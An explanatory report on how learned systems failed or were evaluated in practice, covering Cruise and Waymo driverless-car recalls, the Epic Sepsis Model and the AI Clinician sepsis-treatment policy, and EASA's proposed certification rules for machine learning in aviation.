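On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that it moved about 20 feet at 7 mph with the woman pinned underneath, which probably made her injuries worse (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

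Cruise's software miscategorised the collision, according to The Hill's *GM recalls nearly 1,000 driverless cars after San Francisco collision*. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that the software had inferred an impact on the car's side. Pulling out of traffic was the wrong response with a person under the car, though it is often sensible after a minor side impact because a stationary car can cause another crash.

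Staying still after a minor collision usually just blocks traffic, while moving with a person underneath can kill them. A car that cannot rule out a person underneath should therefore stay where it is, even if a minor side impact is the more likely explanation.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* contains only "NR", presumably "not reported". The documents therefore support the conclusion that the software made a mistaken inference and then carried out a harmful programmed response, but they do not show whether unfamiliar data caused the mistake.

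### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has filed several recalls over how its cars drive. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by installing new software itself or restricting where the cars go, and no one has to take a car to a garage. The American Bazaar (2026) counted six Waymo recalls by June 2026, including earlier ones for low-speed collisions with chains and gates. The table covers the five most recent recalls through November.

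| Recall | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software in all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on driving, with a final remedy still in development at filing |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software in all cars by 29 June |
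| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, and no final remedy by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software before the recall filing |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopping for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

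The new prediction method triggered the fault, which was dangerous because the software ranked clearing the way above staying still. Waymo's remedy removed that ranking. The ranking resembles a badly weighted reward, although Waymo did not say that it had used a reward to train the behaviour. Distribution shift is a poor explanation because the fault appeared when the software changed, not when the cars met a new kind of school bus.

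Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district also complained that Waymo's updates were not working, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo installed the new software gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 12 citations was on 14 November. The car cited that day may not have had the update yet, but the filing does not show whether it did.

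On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was therefore evidently at least partly in the car's response to the hazard. Waymo does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it.

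The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the ODD this way takes effect quickly and requires no change to the driving software, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

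The first reason concerns priorities and the second perception. Unfamiliar arrangements of cones and signs could have caused the perception errors, which would make them examples of distribution shift. But a network can also misread a familiar scene, and Waymo does not compare the closures with its training data or report how many entries each reason explains.

Waymo addressed both problems by improving its cars' recognition of construction zones, giving the zones higher priority and making the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

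### The freeway ban

After the June remedy, Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

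In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV dates one entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), so this may be separate from the 9 November event. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the halt as the second in California that year.

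Waymo filed its two November recalls on 19 November. According to the closed-lane filing, which Wilkins quotes, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This is stronger evidence of a perception problem than the June filing gave, but it still does not show that the closures differed from the training data. By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem. Rivers reports the cars' behaviour around police hand signals and says Waymo had already fixed it, but gives no technical cause.

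The June update's effect is hard to judge. There were 13 known entries in April and May and at least 11 in October and November, but Waymo's fleet grew in between, and the rates can't be compared without knowing how many freeway closures the cars encountered in each period. Entries did continue after every car had received the update.

The school-bus case shows another limitation of software recalls. A company can correct thousands of cars within days, but it can spread a new fault just as quickly. After Waymo's August 2025 release, a feature that had apparently worked before began causing cars to pass school buses illegally.

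### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The basic calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo injury crashes per mile / human injury crashes per mile)

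An 82% reduction means Waymo's rate was 18% of the human rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the company's method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They used the reports Waymo must file with NHTSA to count its crashes that involved an injury, whoever was at fault. They estimated the human rate from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, and adjusted it to match where Waymo's cars drove.

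The human rate needs another correction because people do not report every injury crash to the police. Waymo's researchers have assumed that about 32% go unreported. If the 2026 analysis used the same figure, dropping the correction would reduce the advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's cars would be no safer than people by this measure only if the company had overestimated the human rate more than fivefold.

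Other differences between the two groups are harder to correct for. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would be a more demanding comparison. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. The company can also keep its cars off the road during floods, while many human drivers go out anyway. Waymo did the analysis itself, although regulators and other researchers can check the crash reports it uses.

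The total distance is also still too short to compare death rates reliably. At the recent US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 270 million miles. With so few expected deaths, a difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is much more informative about injuries, which are far more common.

City streets almost certainly make up most of the 270 million miles, since Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The average is therefore mainly evidence about city driving. Even if it included many freeway miles, closed lanes would barely affect it.

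Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. With 82% fewer, Waymo would have about 194. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 miles in total, is next to or inside a lane closure. If the cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the normal human rate, they would have about 11 more. The total would rise to 205, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

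Waymo reports that none of the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury. With so few entries, the injury risk per entry could still be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation treats the entries as independent, although three of them happened on the same day.

Waymo's cars run closely related software, so if one mishandles a road closure, others are likely to do the same. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on 18 May. A separate safety target for construction zones, like the scenario targets that the National Academies committee recommends, would have exposed this weakness even while average safety was improving. It would also measure the risk to road workers separately, since fewer crashes on city streets do not protect a crew from a car that enters its closed lane.

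## Sepsis alerts and treatment advice in hospitals

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with better survival, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Hospitals have tried to use machine-learning software to warn staff about patients at risk and to recommend doses. Researchers have studied the warning systems in daily use but have evaluated the dose recommendations almost entirely on old patient records.

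### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The original model multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters. The software updates each score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

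*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
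| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model caught roughly twice as many as chance would have.

The usual accuracy measure for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63 in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

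Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but hospitals most need help with the cases doctors overlook. The training labels had the same effect here as a flawed reward function.

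Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one suits ordinary doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would miss even more cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

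Epic also pointed out that the model had identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. This is a better argument, because these are the patients an alert could help most. The model raised about 38 alerts for each of these patients. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long staff take to check each one and whether they keep paying attention after dozens of false ones.

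### When COVID-19 changed the patients

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alarms to distribution shift, which it calls dataset shift. A co-author chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts. According to the paper, many more fevers had a viral cause during the pandemic, so the same temperature implied a different probability of bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept shift.

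*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. If every patient with an alert had stayed and only other patients had left, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase must come from patients who triggered more alerts than the patients they replaced.

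Some of those alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, cite an earlier finding that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as patients without it, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

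These findings are compatible. Suppose COVID-19 added three points to every infected patient's score. Those patients' ranking would not change, but many more would cross a threshold of 6. The hospital could correct this by raising the threshold, but in the first weeks of a new disease it would have had few completed cases to base a new one on. Switching off the alerts was therefore reasonable even if the model could still rank patients. As Wong, Cao and colleagues note, hospitals had designed many of their alert procedures for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response.

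Smaller changes can have similar effects. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, new diagnostic codes and payment rules that change how often doctors record sepsis. They recommend that a hospital first run a model without showing its output to staff, and later give staff an easy way to report problems. In Michigan, nurses' complaints led to the shutdown.

### Alerts that follow a doctor's suspicion

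A sepsis model can also appear accurate because its inputs include doctors' decisions. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient may have sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The patient's score rises because earlier patients with similar orders often had sepsis. The doctor then gets an alert about a patient who is already being treated. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour later, a study of the records would count the alert as a successful early warning.

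Researchers call this label leakage. A program that raised an alert whenever a doctor ordered a blood culture would also do well in such a study, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

Kamran and colleagues tested for this problem using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Lactate in the blood rises when organs get too little oxygen. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, with progressively earlier cut-offs for the scores they counted.

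| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Accuracy fell most when the researchers excluded scores from after doctors ordered a blood culture, which they tend to do when they strongly suspect sepsis.

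Part of the drop occurs because prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information and the patient may have fewer symptoms. To estimate this effect, the researchers trained a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop therefore reflects the difficulty of early prediction, and the remaining 0.06 reflects the model's dependence on doctors' decisions. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways, and all the data came from one hospital.

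Epic responded that other organisations had studied the model in real clinical workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, but in a randomised trial led by Yasir Tarabichi in a Cleveland emergency department, patients received antibiotics sooner when the software alerted both doctors and pharmacists. Alerts could have this effect even if they mostly repeat a doctor's suspicion, because a pharmacist who sees one can prepare the drugs faster.

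### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision addressed earlier concerns about the method, including its use of antibiotics as an input. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

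Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores from the months after the revised version went live. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the revised version, which was better at every site and every threshold. The table gives the revised version's results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
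|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is the most encouraging. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers excluded scores calculated after the first order for an antibiotic, lactate test or culture, so this version's predictions evidently reflect much more than doctors' existing suspicions. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the site.

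Copying alert thresholds between hospitals is risky. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of the cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so it would miss many more patients if it used Emory's setting. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two sites made up only of specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

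The last row of the table matters because the model can't make a reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. If those patients count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases at Michigan. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that doctors did not need an alert.

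False alarms are still common. Staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the revised model's AUROC was 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one when predictions counted separately. The results differ because a stay can count as a success on the basis of a single high score, even if most of the other scores were uninformative.

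The definition of sepsis in the 2026 study still depends partly on doctors' behaviour, because a patient counts as a case only after a doctor orders a culture and the patient receives at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could persuade a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who would have had the most to gain from a warning. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

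### The AI Clinician

Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. Vasopressors are drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage them. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor.

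A program can't practise on real patients, and sepsis has no counterpart to the blood-glucose simulator that Pan and colleagues used. The AI Clinician team therefore built a model from past records. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital to develop the policy and 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units to test it. Like ACAS X, the AI Clinician uses a Markov decision process, but its probabilities come from counting what happened to patients.

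- **States.** The program divides each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours. It sorts these steps into 750 groups with similar values of 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Two further states represent death and discharge.
- **Actions.** There are five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations.
- **Reward.** A patient who survives earns +100 points at the end of the record, and a patient who dies earns −100. No other outcome has a term.

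The program then calculates which combination has the highest expected reward in each state. Komorowski and colleagues excluded changes of state seen fewer than five times, so the policy can recommend only treatments that doctors used reasonably often.

On data from the test hospitals, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which presents a later tool for doctors built on this model, describes the potential benefit as a fall in mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

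That would be an extraordinary improvement. Komorowski and colleagues observed that attempts to find new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. The claim is based on an estimate of what would have happened to patients if doctors had treated them differently.

### Judging a policy from past records

The standard method is importance sampling. It uses patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy and gives each one a weight. The weight is the product, over all of the patient's treatment decisions, of

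(probability that the new policy gives this dose) / (probability that doctors give this dose)

If doctors give the recommended dose half the time in a certain state, a patient who receives it has a ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 for that decision. After two such decisions, the patient's weight is 4, so the patient counts as four patients. If the policy recommends only one dose in each state and the doctor gives a different one even once, the ratio for that decision is zero and the patient drops out of the calculation.

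Matches quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, the chance that they agree on 13 decisions in a row is one in 8,192. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured how rare matches were among sepsis patients from the same Boston hospital, using a similar policy with 750 states and 25 actions. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their records covered an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. The estimate therefore depended on a few patients with unusually short stays.

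Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The problem gets worse as a policy departs further from normal practice, which it must do to improve much on the doctors.

The sample can also be biased. With one version of importance sampling, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform both the doctors and the learned policy. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those doctors had judged well enough to go without either, and most of them survived.

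Gottesman and colleagues published this analysis in May 2018, a few months before the AI Clinician paper, and three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. Its developers therefore knew of the difficulty, and for evaluation they changed the policy to give its preferred treatment 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. This keeps every patient's weight above zero, but each of the other treatments has a probability of only about 0.04%. If doctors chose one of them 30% of the time, a single disagreement multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.0014, so nearly all the weight still goes to patients whose treatment matched the policy's choice almost throughout.

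The developers also built 500 versions with different groupings of patients, chose the one with the best worst-case estimate and tested it on other hospitals. This protects against some lucky results. But when they kept the policy fixed and varied the grouping used to model the doctors' behaviour, the policy was clearly better than the doctors only 66% of the time. Gottesman and colleagues found that the grouping also affects the recommendations. When they sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

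Testing at more hospitals does not remove confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. A doctor might give more vasopressor because a patient looks grey and confused. If the 48 variables do not capture that, two patients can look similar in the data even though one was sicker, received a higher dose and died. Doctors at other hospitals also give more treatment to patients who look worse, so the same bias appears in the test data.

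Confounding also weakens the finding that mortality was lowest when doctors followed the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for three policies: a learned one, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three had their lowest mortality where the doctors' doses matched the recommendation. For the no-treatment policy, the graph shows only that patients who needed higher doses were more likely to die. The random policy looked similar because the program's dose levels are based on quartiles of the doses doctors gave. Most of these levels are tiny compared with the largest doses, so a random recommendation is usually close to zero.

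### Odd doses and a reward based only on survival

The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which doctors would almost never do. Nearly all very sick patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no evidence about what happened without aggressive treatment, so the policies favoured minimal treatment because it had no record of bad outcomes.

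This is partly a distribution shift, because the policy recommends treatments in situations where the training data contain few examples of their use. The reward made it possible because it had no term that discouraged leaving a dying patient untreated. Excluding rare treatments, as the AI Clinician did, prevents the most extreme cases, but five examples are still very few for judging a treatment when the outcome is whether the patient is alive days later.

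A reward given only at the end also provides little information about individual doses. A patient in the AI Clinician's data could have up to 18 treatment decisions but only one outcome, and the program has to infer from it which decisions mattered. The reward doesn't favor the smoother of two dose sequences with similar estimated survival, so the program could recommend a high vasopressor dose, none four hours later, and then a high dose again. The developers of ACAS X had to raise their penalties to reduce similar reversals.

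Averages over thousands of patients can hide bad treatment advice. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, therefore examined the treatments that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients. Any hospital could repeat this check, because an experienced doctor can recognise an absurd dose without knowing the patient's outcome. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the system's developers, gives further details of the method.

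Some of the AI Clinician's developers later revised its reward to discourage hazardous choices. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four hazardous dosing scenarios with the help of clinical experts. In the old records, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous treatments than doctors had given in three of the scenarios, and there was no clear difference in the fourth. After retraining with the revised reward, the policy gave less unsafe advice with no loss in estimated value.

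The result suggests that doses could be made safer than under the original reward with little apparent loss in performance. But the estimate of that loss has the same weaknesses as before, and the new penalties cover only four hazards. Setting their size also means deciding how much chance of survival to give up to avoid a hazard. On a reward scale from −100 to +100, each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so a policy would avoid a dose with a 10-point penalty unless it raised the estimated chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. That may be wise when the estimate is unreliable, but a doctor would want to know about the trade-off.

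### Narrower questions since 2025

More recent work has used computers for a simpler decision, when to add a second drug in septic shock. Doctors usually treat this condition, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, but they disagree about when to add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to derive a rule for starting vasopressin, then tested it on records from more than 200 other US hospitals.

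The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Patients whose treatment was similar to what the rule recommended had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

A decision about whether to start one drug is easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 treatments every four hours, because many more patients will have received treatment that matches the rule. Doctors can also understand the recommendation and question it. However, a rule that nearly triples a drug's use is a large departure from practice. The comparison still depends on the records containing every important reason doctors gave vasopressin to some patients and not others.

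Randomly assigning patients to the rule or to normal care would remove that problem, but as of December 2026 no randomised trial appears to have reported whether treatment advice from reinforcement learning improves survival in sepsis.

Such a trial would also test how doctors use the advice, since they can reject it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines this with critical care physicians, using patient cases for which experts have rated the possible treatments. It separates decisions that match a treatment the AI mentioned from decisions in which the physician chose a neighbouring option or something else. It also compares the physicians' choices with what would have happened if they had always agreed with the AI. A policy can therefore influence treatment even when the doctor does not adopt its exact dose, and an estimate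 that assumes doctors always follow the policy would leave out this influence.

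## How aviation regulators propose to approve learned systems

Hospitals discovered many of the weaknesses in sepsis software after putting it into use, but aircraft makers have to convince a regulator first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules for learned software, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's November 2025 proposal as the first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI across all aviation sectors. Manufacturers want such rules because learned software can do things that conventional engineering can't readily achieve. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

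### From tracing code to examining data

Because an auditor cannot trace requirements to particular numbers in a neural network, EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance. The developer declares an operational design domain (ODD), then shows that the training and test data cover it and that the trained network performs well enough throughout it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the latest draft, EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. If the network makes a mistake, an auditor can at least check whether the data included that kind of case.

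EASA worked on the idea with Daedalean, the company whose landing system flew in Florida. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) adapts this into a W. For a landing camera, the steps might be:

1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system, such as a maximum error for each runway corner.
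2. They collect and label images and divide them into training and test sets.
3. They choose a network design and a training method, then train the network.
4. They verify the result of training on images that the network has not seen.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted version.
7. They check the data and the training again, independently.
8. They verify the network's requirements, then those of the whole system.

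Training is at the bottom of the first V, and conversion is at the bottom of the second. Testing the converted network matters because a network can behave differently on another processor, as Lockheed's dogfighting policies did. The independent check in step 7 could catch faulty labels like those used to train the first Epic Sepsis Model.

### What an applicant must show

EASA set out its objectives in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper partly applies the objectives to example systems, including Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing.

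One objective concerns data coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the objective's expected means of compliance, which requires the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Data are complete if they include every relevant part of the ODD, and representative if those parts appear about as often as they will in service.

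These two goals conflict when a condition is rare. Suppose one approach in 10,000 combines a wet runway with a low sun. A representative set of 10,000 test images would contain about one such image, which is too few to show how well the network handles the condition. The developer needs about 300 such images without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 1% of them. The developer can test each condition separately with enough examples, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

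An applicant must also show generalisation, which means that the network works on inputs it did not train on. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how misleading a test can be. If n test images are independent, the chance that the error rate on the test differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

A developer needs about 18,400 images to be 95% confident that the two rates are within one percentage point of each other, and 1.84 million to be as confident that they are within a tenth of a percentage point. Successive images from one approach look much alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. The formula also fails under distribution shift, so evidence about generalisation can be no stronger than the evidence that the data are representative.

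In a paper for other countries' regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their tests include abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect worse performance, changing data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. For a landing camera, after each flight an airline could compare the runway corners identified by the network with corners calculated from the aircraft's recorded position. This would reveal a gradual decline without waiting for users to complain.

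The same paper lists configuration control, which means tracking the exact version of a system in use. An airline that retrains a network could introduce a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 update did, even if the new data are better.

EASA has been clearer about what applicants must show than about how to show it. It managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to look for concrete methods and has published the final report. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, still finds that developers have no further guidance on how to define the ODD and related concepts, and proposes a framework to fill this gap.

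### Why the first rules left out rewards

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

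NPA 2025-07, which EASA proposed on 10 November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links EASA's work to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

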